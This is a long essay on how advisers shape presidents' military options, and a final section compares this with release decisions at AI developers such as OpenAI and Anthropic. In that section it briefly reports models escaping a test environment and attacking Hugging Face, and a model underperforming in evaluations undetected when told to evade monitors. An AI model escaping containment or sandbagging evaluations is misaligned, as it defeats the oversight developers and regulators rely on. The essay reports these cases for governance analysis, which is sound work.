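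Esper and Milley discouraged the options they disliked more subtly, by stressing what those options would require. After an attack on a Saudi oil complex in September 2019, Trump wanted the harshest response. The two men told him how many troops he would first have to send to the Middle East, knowing that he wanted fewer there, and "he would back off," Esper writes in his memoir, according to a summary in the Iran Times. They did the same a few months after Soleimani's death, stressing the preparation, the extra forces and the likely loss of planes, ships and troops. Esper and Milley may have given honest estimates, but Esper writes that he used them to put the president's appetite for war "back on ice". Critics of the Bosnia and Syria figures had no similar admission to cite.

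### What General Caine told Trump before the war

In Trump's second term the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was General Dan Caine, who had retired with three stars before Trump recalled him. According to *Balancing act*, a February 2026 CNN report by Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky based on ten current and former officials, Caine wanted to avoid what he saw as Milley's mistakes. Milley had often clashed with Trump. Caine was more reserved around the president and avoided weighing in too directly on decisions.

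By then Trump was considering a second attack on Iran, having bombed three of its nuclear sites in June 2025. He did not lack options. Caine's plans ran from strikes on missile and nuclear facilities to killing Iran's top leaders in order to force a change of regime. What worried Caine, by several accounts, was what would follow:

- **A long war:** he told Trump and other officials that the United States could become entangled, two sources said in Axios' *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* (2026).
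- **Weapons and allies:** he expressed concern that munitions shortages and a lack of allied support would put American personnel in more danger, the Washington Post reported, as summarised in AFP's *Top US military officer warns of Iran strike risks* (2026).
- **Difficulty:** he described any action against Iran as far more complex than the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Israel Hayom (2026).
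- **The outcome:** in a Situation Room meeting that ran three times longer than scheduled, he could not predict what a regime-change operation would lead to, CNN's sources said.

Trump rejected these reports on 23 February. He said that Washington would "easily" beat Tehran (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026, *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks*). He also wrote that Caine would like to avoid war but thought a war would be "something easily won".

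Caine's spokesman told CNN that he "does not advocate for a single course of action". Anonymous sources broadly agreed, though they described his attitude differently. One called him a "reluctant warrior" on Iran, and another said he was not sceptical but "clear-eyed and realistic". In 2025, however, Caine had reportedly recommended that Trump wind down an expensive campaign against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen. Trump announced a ceasefire soon afterwards.

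There is a reasonable case for Caine listing options without recommending one. It leaves the president free to choose and avoids the risk that "best military advice" will leak. But it doesn't tell the president which option the most experienced person in the room would choose, which he might want to know. A source familiar with Caine's dealings with Trump told CNN that Caine was "definitely pulling punches" compared with what he said to other officers. Caine's spokesman said he never pulls punches.

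According to the leaks, the general feared a long war, but Trump said after the same briefings that the general expected an easy one. Trump may have misreported him, or the leaks may have exaggerated his doubts. Both men may also have been describing the same advice. A careful briefing would have said that American forces could destroy a great many Iranian targets, and that this might not get Iran to do what Trump wanted. A listener who wanted to attack could take away only the first point, and because the briefing ended without a recommendation, nothing in it would have forced him to notice the second.

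Trump had few other ways of hearing military doubts. Axios reported that Caine was the only military leader briefing him on Iran in the weeks before 23 February. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had not spoken to Trump since the crisis began in early January, though his predecessor had briefed both Trump and Joe Biden. Among civilians, Vice President JD Vance raised the risk of entanglement and Trump's envoys asked for more time to negotiate, while Senator Lindsey Graham and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, pressed for strikes.

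### The warnings of July and August

On 28 February, Trump announced "major combat operations" with Israel against Iran. A two-week ceasefire followed, and talks in Pakistan in April failed. Trump extended the ceasefire and kept up a blockade, but by June the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again, according to ABC News' *Tehran says overnight US strikes render ceasefire 'meaningless'* (2026). CBS News' *U.S.-Iran Latest* reported that Trump declared the ceasefire over in July.

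Late that month Trump seemed ready to approve what he called a "massive" new operation. Vance and Caine raised concerns about escalation at a White House meeting on Friday 24 July, as the bombing appeared to pause, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026). Trump then backed away, but Caine's concerns were not the reported reason. Trump changed course after Middle Eastern allies warned that Iran might attack their energy facilities, according to Ynet's *Trump’s top general seeks Iran war ‘off-ramp’ as US military options narrow* (2026), which relays a CNN report of early August. Trump could still order the strikes later.

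The same report said Caine had been telling Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and CIA director John Ratcliffe that the United States needed an "off-ramp". He thought escalation could backfire and air power alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's aims. He held side conversations to align positions before meetings with the president. He was more careful with Trump. The Jerusalem Post's *US Gen. Dan Caine looking for alternatives to military escalation in Iran* said he raised his concerns delicately at a recent meeting and added that if operations went ahead, "we could absolutely wreck them". His spokesman dismissed such accounts as "agenda-driven" and said the sources had not been party to the conversations.

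If the reports are accurate, Caine had a good deal of influence over what Trump heard, even if he never named a favourite, because he got the vice president, the secretary of state and the head of the CIA to agree beforehand on the limits of the options. This resembles the Pentagon's habit of settling on a single position before it meets the other departments. In Caine's defence, he was reportedly also looking for alternatives within limits that Trump had set.

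Those limits explain part of the shortage. Trump did not want to send ground troops into Iran, and he believed sustained bombing would make Tehran accept his terms. Caine told Congress in late July that "airpower has its limits". If a president rules out one means but keeps an aim that the others may not achieve, even an honest staff will present a list in which no option fully works.

### Complaints from both sides

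Critics have attacked Caine's position from opposite directions. In *When Staying in the Room Stops Being Enough*, O’Neill (2026) asks whether an adviser who softens his judgment to keep his access has defeated the purpose of having it. When he wrote on 31 August, the war had killed 18 Americans and wounded 757, and the administration was seeking another $67 billion for it. Some of the February warnings had come true by then. The war had lasted six months, and munitions were running low enough to affect planning for China and Russia. These outcomes support Caine's judgment, but they are not evidence of how plainly he put it to Trump.

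In the Yorktown Institute's *The President's Military Options Are Dangerously Limited*, Seth Cropsey, who heads the institute, argues that the military has too much influence. He blames the campaign's failure to secure American objectives on a culture in which the military tries to set policy and prefers to fight the wars it wants. He objects to Caine being the only official source of military advice to Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and he wants the president to hear several professional views.

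The July debate gives him some support. One source told CNN that parts of Central Command were the only ones in favour of the bigger strikes. A president who heard only from Caine might have missed this second military opinion. As a combatant commander, Cooper had no legal guarantee that the chairman would forward a dissent. In this case, though, a second adviser would probably have strengthened the argument for escalation rather than made Trump more cautious.

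Cropsey and O'Neill disagree about whether the generals have too much influence or too little, but both want the chairman to give the president his own judgment as well as a list of options. Officers had reasons to be wary of giving theirs. Hegseth had pushed out Admiral Alvin Holsey, whose command had doubts about the legality of operations in the Caribbean, and two senior generals on Caine's staff, whom Caine tried and failed to keep. Having several generals in the room would give a president more to choose from only if they thought they could disagree with him and keep their jobs.

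## What document studies and experiments show

Historians and reporters know about the episodes from Kennedy to Trump partly because something went wrong or somebody complained. They have little reason to write about a president who gets a fair list of options and picks one. To find out whether the famous cases reflect a general pattern, political scientists have counted what advisers said in thousands of meetings, including routine ones. Psychologists and marketing scholars have tested how the mix of options on a list affects what people choose.

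### What an adviser's department changes

The political scientist Graham Allison popularized an old rule of thumb about government, "where you stand depends on where you sit," which implies that Pentagon officials will push for force and diplomats for talks. In 2022 the political scientist Robert Schub tested this rule using 61 cases, from Eisenhower's presidency through Carter's, in which a president and his advisers considered using force.

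Schub collected 382 documents, consisting of memos to the president and records of meetings the president attended, with 176 speakers in all. He labelled 475 passages by hand as military if they dealt with the adversary's forces and weapons, or political if they dealt with its domestic politics, its resolve, or the difficulty of turning a battlefield victory into the desired result. A program learned which words marked each kind and sorted 88% of passages correctly in tests. Schub then used it to score each department's advice in each crisis, with higher scores for more political content.

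State Department officials talked more about politics than Pentagon officials did. On a scale from 0 to 1, their advice scored about 0.16 higher than the Pentagon's in the same crisis. The gap was much wider after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, when the State Department scored 0.89 and the Pentagon 0.35. Pentagon officials compared air strikes with mining harbours, while diplomats considered how the Soviets and North Koreans would react.

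The diplomats also sounded less sure. Schub counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable", and found about 56 per thousand in State Department advice against 50 elsewhere, a relative difference of 12% (±11 points). The gap grew to 38% (±27 points) when he compared diplomats talking about politics with Pentagon officials talking about military matters. Before the 1965 intervention in the Dominican Republic, Pentagon officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the country, while a State Department official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were "still uncertain".

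But neither department consistently favored force more than the other. Pentagon civilians took the more aggressive position in 30% of the crises, State Department officials did in 25%, and the two did not really differ in the rest. Individuals also switched sides. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia, and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved it. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial targets in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented.

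Schub left uniformed officers out of that comparison, so it cannot show whether the Joint Chiefs leaned towards force or away from it. His findings on certainty matter more for option menus. Officers may have good reason to sound more confident about an adversary's tanks than about its will to fight, because tanks are easier to count. But a president can still go wrong by giving parts of a briefing more weight because they are stated confidently. In his letter on Syria, for example, Dempsey put dollar figures on military operations, but nobody could have put a comparable figure on the consequences if the regime collapsed.

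Schub argues that presidents encourage this division of labour. He cites a report that Obama criticised Secretary of State John Kerry for bringing him military plans for Syria. A president who tells other departments to stick to their own subject may get better-informed advice, but also discourages anyone outside the Pentagon from offering a rival military option.

### Who is in the room

If an adviser's department does not determine how hawkish they are, their own outlook might. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examined records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, containing 104,504 remarks by 1,134 people.

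Nobody can survey Kennedy's advisers now, and labelling people hawks because they recommended force would make the argument circular. The researchers instead used Cold War surveys that had asked members of the American foreign policy elite about containing communism, Vietnam and the use of force. They used a program to find how the answers varied with education, party, birth decade, military service and other biographical facts, and then to estimate from the same facts how hawkish each person in the meetings was. These estimates are informed guesses based on people's backgrounds, and they will be wrong about some individuals.

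The guesses predicted what advisers said. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th. They also talked more about threats and violence and less about diplomacy.

To see whether presidents followed this advice, the researchers identified 950 decisions about adversaries. They classified 702 as conflictual, which covers everything from threats and higher military spending to the use of force. The table shows how many conflictual decisions their models predict per meeting as one factor moves from its lowest value to its highest and the others stay at their averages.

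| Factor | At its lowest | At its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' hawkishness, weighted by how often each spoke | 0.136 | 0.420 |
| President's own hawkishness | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| American power, on a standard index | 0.203 | 0.315 |
| Recent military challenges to the United States | 0.243 | 0.248 |

A president with the most dovish advisers made about one conflictual decision in every seven meetings, compared with about three in every seven for a president with the most hawkish advisers. Few real staff changes would move a president from one extreme to the other, so replacing a single adviser would usually have a much smaller effect.

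The result for presidents is weaker evidence because there were only eight of them, and Eisenhower alone accounts for a third of the meetings and 44% of the decisions. That is too little to conclude that a president's own outlook hardly matters.

### Whether presidents simply pick people who agree with them

A sceptic would say that belligerent presidents hire belligerent advisers, in which case the advisers' views only reflect the president's. Jost and colleagues checked this in several ways:

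- They compared meetings within the same administration, which holds the president constant. More hawkish advice still went with more conflictual decisions.
- Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, which would be odd if presidents hired only people like themselves.
- They controlled for the topic under discussion, in case presidents invited hawks to meetings on subjects where they already wanted a fight.
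- They set the meetings aside and looked at the National Security Council's senior members month by month. The United States got into more military disputes when those members were more hawkish.

An earlier version of the article, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues' *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), also compares the people appointed to senior national security jobs since Truman with the runners-up. The appointees were not systematically closer to the president in hawkishness.

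These checks make the sceptic's explanation much less likely but cannot rule it out. A president who has privately decided to get tough this month may let the hawks talk longer, and the main measure would count that as the hawks' influence. The monthly comparison avoids this problem because it ignores who spoke, but it doesn't rule out that presidents appoint hawks when they expect trouble.

The records also bear on the dispute about whether staffs restrict presidents' choices or presidents choose to defer. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of presidents' remarks asked for information, ideas or recommendations, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement, so few of these presidents were just listening to a presentation. But presidents and advisers can have an active discussion even when the options are poor. This method would count the November 2009 session in which Obama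 complained that he had only one option as a president seeking advice and advisers debating it.

In a later chapter, *The Role of Advisors*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) write that advisers influence leaders in three ways: by offering counsel, controlling agendas and applying political pressure. The meeting records mostly capture counsel. An adviser who controls the agenda exerts much of their influence before the president enters the room, and one who applies pressure may do it through the press or Congress.

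In a talk, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Schub described research that comes closer to this earlier stage. He reported that hawkish advisers have more influence, as do advisers who put in more effort before meetings, but that these are different people. Hawks have more influence because others, especially conservative leaders, defer to them. The finding about effort is consistent with staffs gaining power by doing the preparation, although advisers who work hard before a meeting don't necessarily decide which options reach it.

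### Whether departments can check one another

Advisers can give a leader bad information whether or not they are hawkish, and other departments are not always in a position to notice. In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost asks why leaders start international crises that end badly. By his count, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the crises they have started since the Second World War. He blames many of these failures on the rules for how diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise the leader, and sorts those rules into three types.

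| Type | How information moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Departments reach the leader and can see and challenge one another's reports | India after it created a National Security Council in the late 1990s |
| Siloed | Departments reach the leader but cannot check one another | Pakistan in the 1990s |
| Fragmented | Departments struggle to reach the leader at all | The Soviet Union for much of Khrushchev's rule |

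In a siloed system, the leader may receive a lot of information, but nobody can tell him which parts are wrong. In a fragmented system, officials also lose the incentive to gather information, because their work will not affect the decision. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate investigates less when he expects to be overruled.

Jost tested the argument with data on institutions around the world from 1946 to 2015. He examined whether leaders did better in the crises they started when officials could easily get information to them and departments shared it freely. Leaders with both advantages were less likely to start crises that failed to advance their goals. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, a separate study covering 1949 to 2012, he concludes that institutions help to explain most of China's miscalculations.

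Jost's cases suggest that the missing information often existed somewhere in the government. Before Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil heights in 1999, its diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate the move. When Lyndon Johnson escalated the Vietnam War in 1965, several war games had forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Institutions kept these warnings from effectively reaching the leader.

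However, leaders choose their institutions, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Jost argues that leaders avoid integrated systems when they fear that well-informed officials could harm them politically. A leader that suspicious of his own government might also misjudge foreign ones, and would then do badly under any system. The comparison across countries is still useful because it shows that the problem is not unique to Washington or the American military.

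It also complicates the usual advice to get departments to cooperate. In Jost's theory, shared information helps because departments can use it to expose one another's mistakes, so a president benefits only if they keep arguing in front of him. The Pentagon's habit of agreeing on one position beforehand discourages such arguments.

### Middle options and decoys

Throwaway options make no difference in Romer and Rosenthal's model, but consumer research suggests that adding an option can change how people choose among the others.

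In 1989 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which a product gains buyers when it becomes the middle choice. He published the best-known demonstration with the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1992. People choosing between cameras priced at about $170 and $240 split evenly. In another group, which could also choose a $470 camera, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those in the second group who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, 72% chose the $240 model, compared with 50% in the first group.

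Simonson also found that the effect was stronger when people expected to justify their choice to others. A president always has to do that, and "I rejected both extremes" is an easy defence. Riedel presented his Afghanistan recommendation as a sensible middle course, which would have suited this tendency.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had reported a related pattern, the attraction effect, in 1982. People become more likely to choose an option when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the rest. Dan Ariely gives a popular example in *Predictably Irrational* (2008). He offered 100 students three subscriptions to The Economist: online for $59, print for $125, or both for $125. Nobody chose print alone, 16 chose online and 84 chose both. When he removed the print-only offer, 68 chose online and 32 chose both.

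A staff that preferred an air campaign to a blockade could try the same trick by adding a second air campaign that cost more and achieved less. If someone did pad the list that Trump's advisers gave him before the killing of Soleimani, the padding would have relied on the compromise effect instead, because the extra option was extreme rather than plainly inferior.

### Failed replications

The attraction effect is often hard to reproduce. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appeared when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually vanished when people saw pictures or tried the product. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. In 2021 Peter Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett tested it with films that people already knew and found no effect.

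Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the decoy effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference. Simonson also replied, arguing that some of the failed tests had been badly chosen. These replies are reasonable, but they narrow the claim from a general fact about choice to an effect that occurs under the right conditions.

Parts of that setting resemble a presidential briefing. A slide that lists troops, cost and expected casualties describes each option in numbers, and the effect holds up best when options are described that way. But unlike students choosing a subscription, presidents often arrive with strong views and can discuss an option for weeks with people who dislike it.

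Most of this dispute concerns decoys that are plainly worse than another option, so it does not settle whether an extreme option pushes people towards the middle. Even if extreme options do have this effect, people who choose the middle may not be making a mistake. The economist Birger Wernerfelt argued in 1995 that buyers who are unsure what they need can learn from the range on sale, because sellers stock what people usually want. A president might similarly infer that his planners regard the middle of their list as normal. General Dempsey's account of officers who routinely develop three levels of risk and execute the middle one suggests that the president would often be right. On this explanation, padding the list with extreme options works only while the president believes that his planners chose the range honestly.

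No experiment has tested whether adding throwaway options to a list changes a president's decision to use force, so the claim that it does is still a plausible guess.

### Officers choosing from a growing list

In 1997, Alex Mintz, Nehemia Geva, Steven Redd and Amy Carnes tested a group closer to real decision-makers, 44 officers and staff at the US Air Force Academy. They gave participants a scenario in which a hostage crisis followed one small country's invasion of another. The options ranged from staying out to using force. A computer displayed a grid with the options on one side and considerations, such as the military and political consequences, on the other. It recorded which boxes each person opened and in what order.

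Some participants saw every option at the start, while others saw new ones appear along the way, and this affected how they searched for information. Participants generally seemed to first drop options that failed on some important consideration, then compare the rest more carefully.

Screening of this kind makes it easier for staff to block an option. Suppose a president scores an option 9 out of 10 militarily and 1 out of 10 politically. If he gave both scores equal weight, it would average 5 and beat an option that scored 4 on both. But if he first drops anything that is politically hopeless, he never compares the two. Staff who wanted to block the first option would only need to convince him that it failed on that one point. Esper and Milley may have done something like this with their troop figures for Iran.

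Screening also gives a reason to doubt that extreme options work as decoys. If a president discards an extreme option at once, it might have little effect on how he compares the others.

The experiment is better evidence of how officers search than of whether a staff could steer them, since nobody in it was trying to. The participants also chose from a list, whereas officers in real crises mostly write the list themselves. Still, very few experiments on the use of force have recruited people this close to the work.

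Researchers disagree about how much that matters. In 2006 Mintz, Redd and Arnold Vedlitz gave students and military officers the same counterterrorism problem and found significant differences in how they decided. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer, who co-wrote the study of presidential meetings, reviewed experiments that had used both elites and ordinary citizens and found that the two groups usually responded to the treatments in similar ways. That gives some reassurance about using ordinary participants, but even a cabinet secretary answering a survey doesn't face the staff, rivals and risk of losing a war that come with a real decision.

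### Options that left no trace

Archives have a bigger gap than laboratory experiments do. They record what advisers told the president but not the options someone dropped earlier. If a staff removed every unwelcome option before a meeting, the record might show only calm agreement. The collection that Jost and colleagues built leaves out meetings the president did not attend. It would have missed Mullen's reported refusal to provide the 20,000-troop option for Afghanistan if that had happened in the 1960s. It would also have missed the choices that Casey discussed with Rumsfeld and Pace but never showed to Bush.

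The records are also limited by date. Schub's end with Carter and the larger collection ends in 1988, before Bosnia, Iraq, Afghanistan and the strikes on Iran. Jost and colleagues found broadly similar results when they left out decisions about the Soviet Union, which suggests that the pattern was not just a product of that rivalry. But they had records of only 83 meetings under Reagan.

Some recent work returns to agenda setting. Snyder (2025) catalogued every issue raised at National Security Council meetings from 1947 to 1993 and found that crises crowded out other matters. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account of the overloaded superior. If presidents spend their meetings on the current emergency, staff can prepare plans for the next one with little supervision, and those plans will be the ones available when it comes. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, a 2025 review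 by Jost and co-authors, sorts research on how officials shape decisions partly by how centralised the decision is.

Snyder's catalogue lists meeting topics, though, so it doesn't show whether a meeting on Vietnam had two options to consider or ten. To measure what staffs leave out, researchers would have to compare early drafts of options papers with the versions that reached the president. For the 1961 war plan, historians have pieced together much of that record by hand, from Kaysen's sketch of a smaller attack to Lemnitzer's reply. They could do so because the White House had written down an alternative. Staffs probably reject many options before anyone writes them down.

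## Who prepares release decisions at AI developers

Before an AI company decides whether to release a powerful model, its staff test it, write up the risks and recommend what to do. An executive then chooses to release the model, release it with limits or to selected users, delay it, or withhold it. Several leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before it is used or released. Anyone can read these frameworks, whereas historians had to piece together much of the Pentagon's procedure from archives and memoirs. But the frameworks show only how a company intends to decide, and an actual decision may go differently.

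### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangerous kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

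OpenAI staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides.

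The same executive appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them. The group also promises to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This resembles the Pentagon's test of acceptability, because advisers consider what the company will tolerate before the executive sees their advice.

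In the summer of 2026 OpenAI reorganised the staff who help prepare its release decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Constantin objected that no single team has an overview of all the risks.

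Assessing risks separately could matter, as it did when American nuclear planners working from separate instructions assigned three weapons where one would have been enough. Risks from AI can also overlap. OpenAI warned in its framework that a model able to get past monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Jain and the advisory group can notice such connections if the separate assessments contain enough detail.

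### How OpenAI applied its rules to Astra

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model. OpenAI's framework called for halting development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Other OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

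OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in some training and stricter isolation and monitoring. It also commits OpenAI to revising the framework. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two weeks later, states that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

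OpenAI had more options than releasing Astra or withholding it. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, then released it broadly while initially limiting its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's posts describe this approach without describing the options it rejected.

OpenAI defined the stronger requirements, tested Astra against them and judged that it had passed, all within four weeks of first suspecting that the model was Critical. The company also accepted real burdens, including monitoring that added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Still, an outsider cannot tell whether it chose any of the requirements because Astra could meet them.

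### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, centers on a document called a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check it for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

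The report and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

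Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so it can release a new model between them. If the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for risk, the company must publish a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant release decisions. Even so, Risk Reports will often cover models that customers are already using.

The policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) added both powers in April. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The board receives it only after the two executives have approved it, so a required review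 can arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* made internal councils, rather than a named executive, responsible for approving releases. A model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could be released generally only after the appropriate council judged the safety case adequate. The framework named three councils but did not specify which would decide. Google has since revised the framework.

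### Five questions from the military cases

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Military advice to a president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may add an option? | The advisory group can propose other release conditions | Outside reviewers can recommend ways to reduce risk; no duty to set out alternatives | Mostly military planners, unless the White House finds its own |
| Does anyone record rejected options? | The group's decision and reasoning, but not necessarily options dropped earlier | Internal feedback, but not necessarily options dropped earlier | Often not |
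| Who supplies the estimates? | OpenAI staff, with outside tests in some cases | Anthropic staff, usually with outside comments | The combatant command and the Joint Staff |
| What happens if no one decides? | A High or Critical model waits until leadership accepts its safeguards | A new model needs approval, but models on sale stay on sale | Existing policy continues |
| Does dissent reach the decision-maker? | No rule for forwarding a minority view within the group | Internal feedback travels with the report | The chairman must forward dissents from the other chiefs, but not from commanders |

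Neither framework requires a set of options. OpenAI's reports assess a proposed release, and Anthropic's must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. An executive who wanted to compare full release with a three-month delay would have to ask someone to develop the delay as an option. Obama faced the same problem over Afghanistan in 2009. Astra's staged release shows that a developer can prepare an option between full release and no release, but the rules let its staff and executives decide whether to do so.

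Anthropic's handling of dissent is closer than OpenAI's to the law that protects members of the Joint Chiefs, because Anthropic's chief executive sees colleagues' criticisms as well as a report that may have been revised to answer them. At OpenAI, a divided advisory group could submit a single recommendation, as the Pentagon often does. Staff at both companies can report breaches of their company's framework. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and offers a recipient outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. However, a release that an employee thinks is unwise may not breach the framework.

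The default outcome has changed most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In the 2026 policy, the commitment to delay is firm only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

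The AI industry's version of the bleak forecast for inaction is that someone less careful will get there first if a company waits. This may well be true, but it can justify almost any release, and Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict its use. When the argument plays a major role in a decision at Anthropic, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must also analyse competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it confirms what the rival has done, publicly admits the change, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Military planning has no obvious counterpart to these rules, but they depend on someone at the company acknowledging that the argument influenced the decision.

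The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy ultimately depends on trust, because it is flexible and Anthropic can change it at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who are themselves bound by the policy, draft the changes, which need approval from the board after it consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The AI model being assessed could distort the estimates used to decide on its release. No president has faced this problem with military estimates, because bombers could not distort what Lemnitzer's planners concluded about them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on release day that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers adversarially instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra respected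 safety restrictions more reliably than the earlier model. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems can automate research, since they might by then be doing much of the risk analysis.

### What public officials can do

Officials can require a developer to explain its decision, and European officials now have further powers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses the model, writes the report and documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it "may" seek outside experts' views. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the risk for EU purposes.

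These documents cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's own framework does. Under them, a risk is systemic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. They also cover harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, so the rules brought the subject back. However, OpenAI has defined no risk tiers for manipulation and says its approach is still exploratory. Similarly, Kissinger asked for limited nuclear options but did not get a plan.

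Developers also influenced the questions that officials ask. GovAI reports that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Starting from these frameworks was sensible, since few others had tried to write such rules, but it also gave the regulated companies an early form of agenda control.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The AI Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before release. The Commission will probably start with the developer's report in most cases, but it can also run its own evaluation. The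 usefulness of this power depends on whether the Commission has enough people who can do the tests.

In the United States, Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would probably rely on developers' documents to different degrees:

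- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Without them, the regulator might have to judge a model largely against the developer's own framework.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release. A developer's application would be the natural starting point, and the government's evaluations would be the check on it.
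- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They could see work that never reached a final report, though most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

If approval were required, a model would stay unreleased until an official acted, so officials would be less likely to approve a model simply because they had run out of time. But the developer would have a strong reason to describe delay as a disaster, perhaps by pointing to competitors in China, and an official without independent advice would struggle to judge that forecast.

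### How far the military comparison goes

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* draws on aviation and nuclear power, where operators must present structured arguments about risk. The companies' frameworks do not compare release decisions with military advice. That comparison is an inference from military and company procedures, not an established finding.

The comparison with military staffs works best where the staff preparing a decision know much more than the person making it and have a stake in the answer. A chief executive cannot rerun months of tests, any more than Obama could recalculate the troop requirement for every Afghan district. The people who designed a safeguard may also be reluctant to report that it fails. In both settings, staff may hold much of the real authority over a decision that formally belongs to the executive.

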